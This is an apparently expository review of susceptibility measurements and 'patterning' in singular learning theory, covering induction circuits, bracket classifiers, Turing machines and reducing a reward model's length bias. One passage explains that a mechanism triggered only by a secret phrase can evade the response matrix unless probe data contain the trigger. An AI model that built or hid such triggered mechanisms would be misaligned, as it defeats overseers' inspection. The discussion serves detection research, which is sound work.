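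The two routes agree in a model with one weight. Let the prior be flat, the original loss and φ both be w²/2, the loss on the new data be 3w²/2, and nβ = 100. The posterior is then a bell curve with variance 0.01, and the average of φ is 0.005. Mixing in a share h of the new data multiplies the loss by 1 + 2h, so the average becomes 0.005/(1 + 2h). Its rate of change at h = 0 is −0.01, and dividing by 100 gives χ = −0.0001. The other route takes minus the covariance of φ and ΔL. Here ΔL is w² and the covariance is 0.01², or 0.0001, so χ is again −0.0001. The response is negative because the loss on the new data is more sensitive to this weight, so adding that data narrows the posterior.

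Researchers sample the posterior near the trained weights using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the same noisy form of gradient descent used to estimate the LLC. They record the observable and the relevant losses during sampling and calculate the covariance from these values.

The change in data can be as small as a single token. If ℓ is the loss on token y in context x, the per-token susceptibility is −Cov(φ, ℓ − L), and averaging this over tokens of code gives the susceptibility to code. Researchers subtract each head's average before interpreting the sign. A negative value then means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make y less likely, so the head is probably helping to predict y. Baker and colleagues say that the head "expresses" y in this case, and that it "suppresses" y when the value is positive, which means that the same changes tend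 to make y more likely.

### Finding a known circuit

The response matrix contains these numbers for many heads and tokens. Researchers look for structure in it with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation.

Baker and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer with three million parameters and 16 attention heads in total. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and analysed the layers separately. In each layer, the first component was nearly uniform across heads, and it accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It separated word endings from word starts and spaces, which suggests that the model's most widespread structure concerns where words begin and end.

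The second component separated the induction circuit from the other heads. Earlier work on the same model had found five heads in this circuit: two that attend to the previous token, one that attends to the current token, and two induction heads that use their output. The second component had positive weights on all five and negative weights on the other eleven. In the data, it contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. Random signs would match the known circuit in both layers about once in 16,000 tries. The circuit also appeared in the second component in all four copies of the model trained from different seeds.

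This component accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so a component's size is a poor guide to its importance. The third component was even smaller and seemed to involve bracket matching, but it also included heads with other roles. The researchers already knew which heads to look for. Someone who didn't would have seen two groups of heads that respond in opposite ways to repeated text, which is a good lead but doesn't yet explain how the circuit works.

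### Finding structure that nobody had looked for

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the same model at different points in training. Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, which make it a point in 16 dimensions. The researchers use UMAP, which draws such points in two or three dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible.

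At step 900 the map was long and thin, with different kinds of token largely mixed together. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500 it thickened as repeated sequences separated from word endings. Over the same period, the second component's share of the variation among repeated sequences rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Other measures had already shown that the induction circuit develops mostly in this period, which supports the interpretation.

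A more surprising feature was a group of spaces and line breaks that separated from the rest by step 9,000 and later rejoined it as a protruding "spacing fin". Tokens in the fin follow other spacing tokens, sometimes hundreds of them, and tokens further out follow more. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has learned to count spaces, possibly using many heads together, but they can't fully explain how. Their tokeniser has only 5,000 tokens and often treats a space as its own token, so a model with a different tokeniser might have no spacing fin.

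*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters. It calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters, groups of tokens with many close neighbours inside the group and few outside it. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, labelled the clusters, and people reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members.

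The clusters reflect how a token is used as well as which token it is. An asterisk is in one cluster when it means multiplication and in another when it marks italics. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they come after a subject. Gordon and colleagues explain this with modes, their term for patterns in the data that link kinds of context to kinds of continuation. They prove that a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes, minus a constant, where the weights depend only on the data. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore be close together, provided the model responds to the modes involved. Computing the modes would require the full distribution of language, so the link between a given cluster and a given mode remains a conjecture.

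Gordon and colleagues also compared their clusters with the features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature. The features came from Pythia-70M, a larger model in the same family, because none were available for Pythia-14M. Several features can be active on one token, while each token belongs to at most one cluster, so the two methods would not match perfectly even if both were right. The matches show that the two methods find some of the same patterns. The unmatched clusters could reflect structure that the autoencoders missed, differences between the two models or errors in the clustering.

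The patterns grouped together in Pythia-14M also remained grouped when the researchers recalculated susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But clustering the larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 clusters, although one would expect larger models to have learned more patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances noisier as models grow, or that responses to more patterns blur the groups. Since then, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) has estimated susceptibilities in the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 9B. Sampling is probably the weakest part of the method. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood, that successive samples are correlated, and that each component needs its own set of samples, so large models take a lot of computation to study.

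### Sensitivity to data and activity on an input

Most interpretability research on language models studies activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. For example, researchers might use a sparse autoencoder to find that a feature for legal language is active on a particular sentence. This finding describes the network's state on that input, with its weights fixed. A susceptibility describes how part of the network would respond if the training data contained slightly more of a given kind of data. Researchers estimate it by letting the weights vary.

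When a model predicts the next word after "The judge", its activations are the same whether that word turns out to be "ruled" or "laughed", because the model has not seen it yet. But the susceptibilities for the two words can differ, because each measures the response to extra examples of one continuation.

The two approaches partly overlap, since changing the weights of one head affects the rest of the network only through that head's output. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses this to show that every change to a component's weights has an equivalent intervention on activations. Inserting the resulting change in output into the original network gives exactly the same prediction as changing the weights. The important difference is that studies of activations relate a component to inputs, while susceptibilities relate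 it to the mix of training data.

This is why the SLT group thinks reading can help with data design. Suppose an engineer finds a feature that is active whenever a model flatters its user. That doesn't tell her which training examples would weaken it. Each entry in a response matrix, by contrast, corresponds to a change she can make to the data, such as adding more repeated phrases or more computer code. Wang and Murfet's patterning starts from the same matrix and works backwards to the data.

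The measurement does not yet provide a training recipe. The observable measures how sharply the loss rises when a head's weights change, so its response is roughly a change in the head's complexity, which someone still has to connect with behaviour. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility describes how an average over nearby weights responds, not what the network does when training continues. It also objects that the framework does not address whether a response is reproducible. This objection seems a little harsh, given that the induction circuit appeared in all four copies of the small model. But agreement on the main pattern does not guarantee that any single entry in the matrix is reliable, and an engineer who wants to change one head needs reliable entries.

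### Whether two algorithms can share the same susceptibilities

A stricter test of structural Bayesianism requires systems whose algorithms researchers already know. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, used simple machines that read a string from left to right and accept it if it contains an A or a 0. Each machine has a starting state, an accepting state, a rejecting state and two spare states with no fixed role. The researchers studied 38,019 machines that answer correctly on every test string, so they could not distinguish the machines by their answers on those strings.

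In some of these machines, accepted and rejected strings never pass through the same state after the start. In others, both kinds use the same spare states. Snikkers and colleagues proved that separate paths leave a mark on the response matrix. Consider an instruction that only rejected strings reach. Misreading it alone cannot change the answer for an accepted string, and one term of the covariance disappears. The matrix entry for that instruction and that string then has the form

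a × b + c,

where a and c depend only on the instruction and b depends only on the string. A block of entries like this has rank at most two, which means that every column in it is a combination of the same two columns. Machines that mix their paths do not have to obey this limit.

The theorem derives a property of the susceptibilities from a known algorithm, but someone reading trained weights has to infer the algorithm from the susceptibilities. In this one family of five-state machines, that inference also held, since every machine whose appropriate blocks had rank two or less kept its paths separate. No one has proved this in general, but it does show that susceptibilities can distinguish algorithms that give identical answers on every test string.

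Different algorithms can still have identical susceptibilities. The covariance formula uses only the prior and how the losses on the training data and probe data vary near the trained weights (the probe data is the text used to measure responses). If these are the same for two networks, the networks have the same response matrix, even if they behave differently on other inputs. For example, a language model might have a mechanism that responds only to a secret phrase. The response matrix will not reveal the mechanism if the phrase appears in neither the training data nor the probe data and no nearby change in the weights makes the mechanism affect other text.

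The leftover first-symbol circuit that Li and colleagues suspected in their bracket networks might be easier to detect than a mechanism that is completely inactive on familiar inputs. If the networks actively suppress the circuit on familiar strings, small changes to the weights could weaken the suppression and alter the loss on those strings, so susceptibilities might reveal the circuit. Susceptibilities could reveal a completely inactive mechanism only if the probe data included its trigger, or something close enough to activate it.

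## Turning a measured response into a data intervention

With a response matrix, researchers can predict how a network's structure would shift if its training data changed slightly. In patterning, Wang and Murfet choose the shift they want and use the same matrix to solve for a change in the data that should cause it.

### The patterning equation

Suppose a designer tracks several observables and can mix several probe datasets into the training data. Let dμ be the list of changes in the observables' posterior averages, and dh the list of changes in the probes' shares of the mix. Each susceptibility in the response matrix χ is the rate at which one observable responds to one probe. For small changes these effects simply add up, so

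dμ = χ dh.

Wang and Murfet leave out a constant factor of nβ, which affects only the units.

This equation predicts structure from data. To design data, one has to solve it for dh, and there are usually many solutions. *Patterning in Practice*, for example, uses a matrix with three rows and 74,508 columns, one column for each training example. A vast number of different reweightings would have the same predicted effect on those three observables. Wang and Murfet choose among the solutions with the pseudoinverse, χ†:

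dh = χ† dμ_target.

If some data change would produce the target, the pseudoinverse gives the smallest one, as measured by the sum of its squared entries. If none would, it gives the smallest of the changes that come closest to the target. A small change is preferable because the equation is accurate only for small changes. But the calculation includes only the observables in the matrix, so the data change may also alter other structure in the network.

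### Pairs of data patterns and structures

The singular value decomposition shows what the pseudoinverse does. It splits any matrix into a sum of simple terms:

χ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term pairs a data pattern v, which raises some probes and lowers others, with a structure u, a combination of observables that move together in response. The number σ measures how strongly v and u are coupled. If the designer changes the data by one unit along v₁, the observables move by σ₁ units along u₁, and the combinations in the other pairs don't change.

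She can therefore deal with each pair separately. To move the observables one unit along u₁, she changes the data by 1/σ₁ units along v₁. For a more complicated target, she finds how much of each structure it contains, divides each amount by that structure's coupling strength, and adds up the corresponding data patterns in the resulting amounts.

In the small language model from *Structural Inference*, the second pair links repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit. A designer who wants more of that structure should therefore reweight the text along the same data pattern that revealed it.

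The coupling strengths in this model are very unequal. Wang and Murfet report that when all 16 heads are analysed together, the first component accounts for 95.75% of the variation in susceptibilities, the second for 2.24% and the fifth for 0.24%. These shares are roughly proportional to the squares of the coupling strengths, so the first coupling is about 6.5 times as strong as the second and 20 times as strong as the fifth. Moving the second structure therefore takes a data change about 6.5 times as large as moving the first by the same amount.

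### Weakly coupled and unreachable targets

The simplest case has three structures and three probe datasets, with each probe affecting only one structure. The response matrix is then diagonal. Let its diagonal entries be 2, 0.1 and 0.

| Structure | Response per unit of its probe | Amount of probe needed for a unit change |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.1 | 10 |
| Third | 0 | No amount is enough |

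If the designer asks for a unit change in all three structures, the pseudoinverse returns 0.5, 10 and 0. The third value is zero because adding the third probe would have no effect, and the third structure does not change.

The 10 is also too large if the units are shares of the training mix, because it would mean 1,000% of the data. Even replacing the whole mix with the second probe would move the second structure by only 0.1, assuming the response stayed linear that far. A change of 0.01 is more realistic and would need 10% of the mix. Dividing by a small coupling strength also magnifies any error in measuring it, although Elliott and Murfet (2026) have proved that estimated susceptibilities converge on the true ones as the amount of data grows.

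The third structure is unreachable with these probes, but a fourth dataset might move it. Wang and Murfet make the same qualification when they describe such targets as inaccessible through the available data perturbations.

Weak coupling also arises when two structures respond to the same data. Suppose the first structure responds to two probes at rates of 1 and 0.9, and the second at rates of 0.9 and 1. Raising both structures by one unit takes about 0.53 of each probe. Raising only the first by one unit takes 5.26 of the first probe and −4.74 of the second, because the probes' effects nearly cancel. An engineer who wanted to weaken flattery but keep ordinary politeness would have this problem if mostly the same examples supported both.

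Whether a coupling counts as weak depends partly on units. *Structural Inference* points out that the scale of h is arbitrary and cautions against reading much into the relative sizes of susceptibilities to different data shifts. The pseudoinverse, however, depends on those sizes. If two probes each move a structure by 1 per unit, the pseudoinverse produces a shift of 1 by using half a unit of each. If a unit of the second probe were instead defined as a mixture with only 10% new data, its measured susceptibility would be 0.1. The pseudoinverse would then use 0.99 of the first probe and, in the original units, only 0.01 of the second, even though the network and the texts were the same. The problem mostly goes away when the columns are individual training examples, because a unit of weight then means the same thing for each of them.

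### What "dual" means here

Wang and Murfet call patterning the dual of interpretability, and in the lay summary of their conference paper they describe it as a process that "inverts" interpretability. They use "dual" only to pair interpretability with data design, and don't prove a duality theorem of the kind found in some branches of mathematics. In linear programming, for instance, every minimisation problem has a partner maximisation problem, and under mild conditions the two have the same optimal value.

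The two tasks share the matrix and its paired vectors. Gordon and colleagues describe the decomposition from the perspective of someone reading the network, as a way of coupling combinations of token sequences with parts of the model. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, likewise describe a matrix that pairs model components with data patterns. A researcher reading the network looks for pairs and tries to interpret them, while a designer picks a model structure from a pair and changes the corresponding data.

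To find which data push a network towards a certain structure, a researcher can multiply that structure by the transpose of the response matrix, χᵀ, which gives the strength of each probe's push. The designer multiplies by the pseudoinverse, χ†, instead. When the structure belongs to a single pair of singular vectors, the first calculation gives σv and the second gives v/σ, so both pick out the same data in the same proportions.

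The transpose and the pseudoinverse can give very different answers for a mixture of structures. In the diagonal example, for a target made up equally of the first two structures, the transpose gives 2 for the first probe and 0.1 for the second, while the pseudoinverse gives 0.5 and 10. The first probe has the greater influence, but the designer needs far more of the second. The designer therefore can't decide which data to change just by finding which data contribute most to a behaviour.

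The two tasks use the same matrix, so it is fair to call them "dual", but success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

### A local approximation

The one-weight model used earlier to explain susceptibilities also shows how the linear approximation goes wrong. In that model, the average of the observable was 0.005/(1 + 2h), where h is the share of new data, and its rate of change at h = 0 was −0.01. Suppose a designer wants to halve the average from 0.005 to 0.0025. The patterning equation gives a share of 0.25, but that would lower the average only to about 0.0033, two-thirds of the way to her target. She would need a share of 0.5 to reach it.

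She can do better by repeating the calculation. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* notes that researchers can also estimate a susceptibility at a data distribution they have already shifted. If she measures again at 0.25 and corrects, she reaches 0.4375, and a third round takes her to 0.496. Wang and Murfet plan an online version of patterning that would adjust the data during training, although their published experiments fix the change at the start.

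The toy model is easier than a network because its best weight stays at zero whatever the mix. In a network, new data can also move the best weights, while the response matrix describes only the neighbourhood of one set of trained weights. *Structural Inference* notes that these weights may no longer be a minimum of the new loss if the new data are very different from the old. Its experiments therefore probe the network with mixtures that contain only 10% new data.

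Retraining is a much bigger step than this kind of probing. A new network starts from random weights, passes through regions where the response matrix may be quite different, and can end up in another valley. The equation doesn't describe that path, so we need experiments to find out whether a matrix measured in one trained network is a good guide to training the next one.

### Weights below zero

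The pseudoinverse can return negative numbers, which mean removing material from the existing data. This is harmless if the data contain enough of the unwanted material. In the example with two overlapping structures, the designer would need to remove 4.74 units of the second probe, which she can't do if the data contain less than that.

*Patterning in Practice* turns the solution into a weight for each training example:

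weight = 1 + α × (the example's entry in χ† dμ_target).

An example scores highly if its effects on the observables match the target, after a correction for observables that tend to respond to the same examples. The number α sets the strength of the intervention. In theory the designer could calculate α from the size of the change she wants, but the researchers instead tried several values because their changes were large enough that the linear approximation might not hold.

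In the main experiment, about 5.3% of the examples, or roughly 3,950, received negative weights. Training on an example with a negative weight rewards the model for doing worse on it. Because the loss has no upper limit, the model could keep improving its score indefinitely by pushing the probability of the correct answer towards zero.

Each of these examples was a pair of answers with a label marking which was better, so the researchers swapped the label and made the weight positive. They describe the swap as a heuristic, and it doesn't have quite the same effect as a negative weight. If the model gives the original label a probability of 0.9, the swapped example pushes against that label nine times as hard as the negative weight would. At 0.5, the two pushes are equal.

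Ordinary text has no opposite label to swap in. A designer could set every negative weight to zero, but then the observables would no longer change as calculated. She could instead search for the best solution among non-negative weights, which is reasonable but a different calculation from the pseudoinverse.

### When the target is a local learning coefficient

For the bracket task, Wang and Murfet want training to favour Nested over Equal-Count. The two rules have equal loss, so the target is to lower the LLC at the Nested solution and raise it by the same amount at the Equal-Count solution.

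The response matrix here has two rows, one measured at each solution, and a column for every training string. If the two rows are uncorrelated and equal in overall size, the patterning equation reduces to changing each string's weight in proportion to its susceptibility at Equal-Count minus its susceptibility at Nested. Wang and Murfet call this difference the susceptibility gap. In general, the two rows need different multipliers, which depend on the rows' sizes and correlation.

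Wang and Murfet treat each entry as a measure of how adding weight to a string affects an LLC. But changing the data both shifts the posterior and changes the loss used to define the LLC. The covariance formula includes only the shift in the posterior.

The difference comes from the definition of the observable. In the main text of *Structural Inference*, the observable is the rise in the loss on the original data. Its definition stays fixed while the data change, so the covariance formula is correct. However, an appendix connecting susceptibilities with LLCs uses an observable that contains the loss on the new data. This observable changes with the data, so differentiating its average produces an extra term.

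Write L_h for the loss when the new data have a share of h, and ΔL for its rate of change at h = 0. The estimated LLC is nβ times the average of L_h(w) − L_h(w*). Its rate of change at h = 0 is

nβ⟨ΔL(w) − ΔL(w*)⟩ − (nβ)² Cov(L, ΔL).

The first part, the direct term, comes from the change in the loss. The second, the covariance term, comes from the shift in the posterior.

A model with one weight shows how much the direct term can matter. Neither paper contains this calculation, but it needs only their definitions. Let the prior be flat, the original loss w²/2 and the loss on the new data w². Mixing in a share h of the new data gives

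L_h(w) = (1 + h) × w²/2.

The posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(nβ(1 + h)). At h = 0, the average of w²/2 is 1/(2nβ), so the direct term is +1/2. The covariance of L and ΔL is the variance of w²/2, which is 1/(2(nβ)²), so the covariance term is −1/2. The two terms cancel, so the LLC doesn't change.

The volume definition gives the same answer. The weights within tolerance ε fill an interval whose length is proportional to the square root of ε/(1 + h). Halving ε divides that length by √2 whatever h is, so the LLC is always 1/2. Someone who used only the covariance term would predict that a 10% share of the new data lowers the LLC from 0.5 to about 0.45.

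The same thing happens in more complicated models whenever new data multiply the whole loss by a constant. The volume at tolerance ε under the new loss equals the volume at a slightly different tolerance under the old one, and the LLC depends only on how the volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. The covariance term reflects the valley's increased steepness, but steepness alone doesn't affect the LLC.

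Practical estimates are more complicated because the sampler's penalty for moving away from the trained weights also limits how far it explores. For the bracket networks, Wang and Murfet set the strength of this penalty to 500 and nβ to 100. With those settings, the one-weight model has a direct term of about +0.083 and a covariance term of about −0.014. The estimated LLC therefore rises as new data come in, although the covariance term alone would lower it. In a steeper valley, the two terms would come closer to cancelling.

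None of this affects *Patterning in Practice*, whose observables are losses on a fixed benchmark and don't change with the training mix, but it does matter for the bracket design. One of Wang and Murfet's two redesigned datasets changed the LLCs as they had predicted, so the covariance term can still give the right direction of change in a real network. The other lowered LLCs they had meant to raise. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation, but leaving out the direct term could also be the cause. Checking would take little extra computation, since the direct term is an average of losses that researchers already record during sampling, minus the same losses at the trained weights.

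## Experiments in which redesigned data changed what a network learned

Wang and Murfet posted the first tests of patterning on newly trained networks in January 2026, using a small language model and bracket classifiers. They kept the same abstract for the ICML 2026 version, still describing tests on two small networks. In September, they and Elizabeth Donoway tested patterning on a much larger model in *Patterning in Practice*, again finalizing the new data before training began. No other group appears to have repeated any of this work.

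### Removing one fin and growing another

In two preliminary experiments, Wang and Murfet chose changes to the training data by hand, rather than with the response matrix, to see whether they would show up in a new model's susceptibilities. They started with the "spacing fin", the group of tokens on the three-million-parameter model's map that follow long runs of spaces. They shortened every run of spaces in the training text to a single space, or to a single line break if the run ended in one, and trained a new model. On this model's map, the fin's tokens were smeared out towards one end. The new model did slightly worse than the old one on the original text and about equally well on the edited text, so the damage seems to be confined to long runs of spaces.

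They then tried to add a fin to the map by giving each closing curly bracket in the training text a 50% chance of being replaced with a run of up to 50 curly brackets. The retrained model's map had a new fin, ordered by how many brackets came before each token, and the model's loss on the original text hardly changed. In both experiments, though, the model's response to numbers also shifted somewhat.

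The second result is weaker than it looks. Wang and Murfet drew the new map from the edited text, which is full of long runs of brackets, and the old map from ordinary text, which has few. Some of the fin might therefore also appear on a map of the original model drawn from the edited text, and this would be easy to check.

### Suppressing and strengthening the induction circuit

The next experiment used the matrix to decide how to change the data. In the same language model, the second component pairs repeated sequences in the text with the induction circuit. Wang and Murfet projected each token's 16 susceptibilities onto this component to get a score, which is strongly negative for tokens that complete a repeated phrase. They then weighted each token in the training loss according to its score. Tokens that scored below −2 had a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the experiment. Tokens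 that scored above zero kept a weight of 1, and the weight changed linearly between those two scores.

The text stayed the same, so at a weight of 0 the model still received repeated phrases as input, but training no longer rewarded it for completing them.

Wang and Murfet trained four models from different seeds at each weight. To save computation, they scored only enough text for about 4,000 training steps, then trained for up to 20,000 steps by repeating that text. This is shorter than the original run of 50,000 steps but well past the point where the circuit normally forms. They tracked the circuit with two standard scores. One measures how closely a head's attention matches that of an induction head, and the other measures how closely it matches that of the previous-token heads that supply the induction head.

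At a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the model's susceptibilities to repeated sequences were about a tenth of their usual size. At weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and scored higher. Models trained at the normal weight typically had one induction head, sometimes two, while those trained at a weight of 4 often had three.

The second component's share of the variation fell from 2.96% at the normal weight to 0.98% at a weight of 0, as expected. But giving this structure more weight did not raise the share, which was 2.88% at a weight of 2 and 2.16% at a weight of 4. These figures come from one model at each weight, and a share can fall because the first component has grown. Wang and Murfet read them as a sign that the circuit formed normally in the up-weighted models. In those models, susceptibilities to repeated sequences rose much sooner but ended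 only slightly larger, so up-weighting seems to have changed when the circuit formed more than how much the model came to depend on it.

Suppressing repeated sequences had the side effect of altering the responses to word endings, word fragments, numbers and opening brackets. All three interventions raised the loss on ordinary text. A weight of 0 raised it most, because completing repeated phrases is a large part of predicting text. The up-weighted models had more of the wanted circuit but were slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

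The experiment also simplified the patterning equation. The second data pattern contrasts repeated sequences with word endings, so the full solution would give more weight to repeated sequences and less to word endings. Wang and Murfet changed only the weights of the repeated sequences.

A bigger gap is the lack of a comparison with a simpler method. It is not surprising that a model fails to learn to complete repeated phrases if training stops rewarding it for doing so. In earlier work on the same model, Wang and colleagues had already defined a repeated sequence as a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the text and whose second token follows the first no more than 5% of the time in general. Reweighting tokens by that rule would require little more than counting pairs. Wang and Murfet did not try it, nor did they reweight the same number of tokens at random as a control, so nobody knows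 how much of the result depended on measuring susceptibilities. They could fairly reply that the rule exists only because other researchers had already worked out what induction heads do, and that a first test ought to use a circuit people understand.

The measurements took a lot of computation. Wang and Murfet count about 7.7 billion forward passes (single runs of the model on one sample) to score the text, roughly 500 times the approximately 15 million needed to train the model.

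They expect the ratio to improve as models grow. If developers enlarge the training set in proportion to the model, training compute grows with the square of the model's size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of samples grows in proportion to it. But this experiment scored every token that it reweighted. If a designer has to do the same for a large model, the number of samples also grows, and the advantage disappears. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model, which would need less compute, to predict the scores.

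### Steering networks towards one bracket rule

The induction experiment changed the strength of one circuit. Wang and Murfet used the bracket task to try to control which of two complete rules a network would learn.

Li and colleagues built this task from 200,000 different strings, half valid and half invalid, and trained each network on them for five passes. They measured which rule a network had learned by its accuracy on the out-of-distribution (OOD) strings, counting Nested's answers as correct, so Nested has an OOD accuracy of 1 and Equal-Count has 0. Only three of the 270 networks rejected every OOD string, as Nested does, and the Nested cluster is at about 0.9.

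Chance strongly affects which rule a network learns. Li and colleagues found that changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the training strings, could in extreme cases change a network's out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. A designer can therefore at most hope to change how many networks learn each rule.

Wang and Murfet took 30 of these networks, all with two or three layers, and measured how each responded to 1,024 strings from the training data. They averaged the responses of the three networks with the highest OOD accuracy to represent Nested, and those of the three with the lowest to represent Equal-Count. Then they looked for the strings where the two averages differed most.

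It helps to picture a string as a path that goes up one step for each opening bracket and down one step for each closing bracket. A properly nested string ends at zero and never goes below it. The strings with the largest differences fell into two recognisable types:

- **Almost nested.** These are valid strings with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(()())))`. The path behaves properly until the last two steps. The theory predicts that adding these strings will raise the local learning coefficient (LLC) of the Nested solution and so favour Equal-Count.
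- **Almost equal.** These strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and at every point the path has spent at least as many steps below zero as above it. An example is `))(())()`. Adding them should raise the LLC of Equal-Count and so favour Nested.

Both rules reject every string of either type, so the new strings contain no information about which rule is right. The test is therefore much more demanding than one that adds correctly labeled strings on which the rules disagree.

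Wang and Murfet wrote a rule for each type instead of simply reweighting the strings they had measured. They generated random strings, kept those that fitted the rule, and used them to replace some of the original invalid strings. Writing the rules took human judgment. For the second type, the highest-scoring strings were valid, but the researchers could not see what these had in common, so they imitated the invalid strings that scored nearly as high.

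They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten seeds and ten data orders.

| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean OOD accuracy of new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | Up for Nested | Up for Nested, almost none for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | Up for Equal-Count | Down for both, and most for Nested | 0.497 |

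With the almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The other dataset had a weaker effect, raising the share of networks following Nested from roughly a third to a little over half, assuming the two clusters sit at about 0 and 0.9. The increase is probably not due to chance, since the difference in means is at least 2.7 standard errors if the networks are treated as independent, though they share seeds and data orders.

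Wang and Murfet attribute the difference in strength to rarity. About 500 of every 100,000 random strings are almost nested, compared with about 3,700 that are almost equal. The redesign therefore made almost nested strings about 70 times as common, but almost equal strings only about 20 times as common.

The LLC of Equal-Count was supposed to rise in the second dataset, but it fell. Nested's LLC fell further, which still favored Nested, so the new networks changed the way the designers wanted, but for a reason they had not predicted. Wang and Murfet suspect the prediction failed because the change to the data was too large, and the new strings did make up about two-thirds of all the invalid ones. The missing direct term could also be responsible.

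In both datasets, the relative change in LLC correctly predicted which rule would gain. But with only two datasets, coin tosses would get both directions right one time in four. A better test would use a series of datasets with increasing numbers of new strings, because the theory should also predict how the share of Nested networks changes as that number grows.

Ordinary errors by the networks may also explain the result. The theory assumes that both solutions fit the new data equally well, so that only complexity separates them. The rules do, but the trained networks only approximate the rules. About 500 of the original 200,000 strings were almost nested. A network that got all of them wrong would lose only a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy and could still pass the 99% mark that every network reached. If the Nested networks were making this mistake, they would also have gotten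 the new strings wrong, and those errors would explain the result without any role for complexity.

Such errors would also undermine the LLC estimates, which assume that the weights are at a minimum of the loss. If the weights are not at a minimum for the new data, the sampler can drift to weights with a lower loss, which lowers the estimate. Wang and Murfet report LLCs for the new datasets but not the old networks' losses on the new strings. Measuring those losses by running the 30 existing networks on the new strings would take minutes.

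As with induction, nobody has compared the method with a person's guess. Someone who knew both rules might have thought of these strings without measuring anything. An almost nested string shows bad nesting only as a dip in the last two steps, so it seems natural that such strings would make it harder for a network to learn to reject strings by their nesting. An almost equal string has plenty of bad nesting and only a small difference in the count, so it seems natural that these strings would make it easier.

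The preprint's figures for the second dataset are also inconsistent. For the first dataset, it describes removing 36,600 invalid strings and adding two copies each of 18,300 new ones, which keeps the dataset the same size. For the second, it describes removing 67,100 and adding four copies each of 19,000, or 76,000 in total. Taken literally, this gives 208,900 strings instead of 200,000, with 52% of them invalid instead of half. If the number removed is right and the dataset stayed the same size, there should have been about 16,800 new strings. An imbalance this small is unlikely to account for the shift towards Nested, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between the two versions.

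### Reducing a reward model's preference for long answers

*Patterning in Practice* applies the method to a reward model, a network that scores answers so developers can train a chatbot with the scores. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. In public collections of these pairs, the longer answer is preferred 56–63% of the time, and reward models tend to amplify this into a strong bias toward longer answers.

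The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 pairs and measured its bias with the RM-Bench benchmark, which has right and wrong answers to 1,327 prompts. Each answer comes in a short version, a longer one, and a longer one with headings and lists. In Easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, in Hard comparisons the wrong answer does, and in Normal comparisons the styles match. A model that judged only by content would do about equally well on all three.

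Their first target was a higher average loss on the Easy comparisons, a lower one on Hard and a slightly lower one on Normal. They solved for a weight for each training pair, retrained from the original Gemma model, and repeated this with five seeds. A second target split the same losses by subject, giving fifteen losses in all.

| Accuracy (%) | Original data | Three-loss target | Fifteen-loss target |
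|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17 under the first target. Overall accuracy did not improve, because the model lost about as much on Easy as it gained on Hard. That is roughly what should happen if it had been using length as a shortcut, since the shortcut gives right answers on Easy. Accuracy on Hard comparisons about general chat rose from 30% to 66%, but on those about computer code it stayed at 29%.

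The worst side effect was on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Good answers to these questions are helpful and usually long, while bad ones are short refusals. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons of this kind fell from 96% to 52%.

The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and the method had reversed the label on more than a quarter of them. When the researchers set these weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the improvement on Hard comparisons remained. This is good evidence that people can inspect a computed data change and repair it. The fifteen-loss target avoided nearly all of the drop without a manual correction, but it lost 4.3 points on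 RewardBench 2.

For a simpler comparison, the researchers also reweighted the pairs by length alone, at the same overall scale as patterning's weights. Accuracy on Hard comparisons then rose above accuracy on Easy ones, so the bias had reversed, and the loss on RewardBench 2 was much larger than with patterning. The reversal suggests that the intervention was too strong, and length weights might do better at a lower strength. Still, patterning's weights clearly reflect more than length, since their correlation with the difference in word count is only −0.23 under the first target and almost zero under the second. Patterning also gave above-average weight to a set of pairs that other researchers had built to counter stylistic bias.

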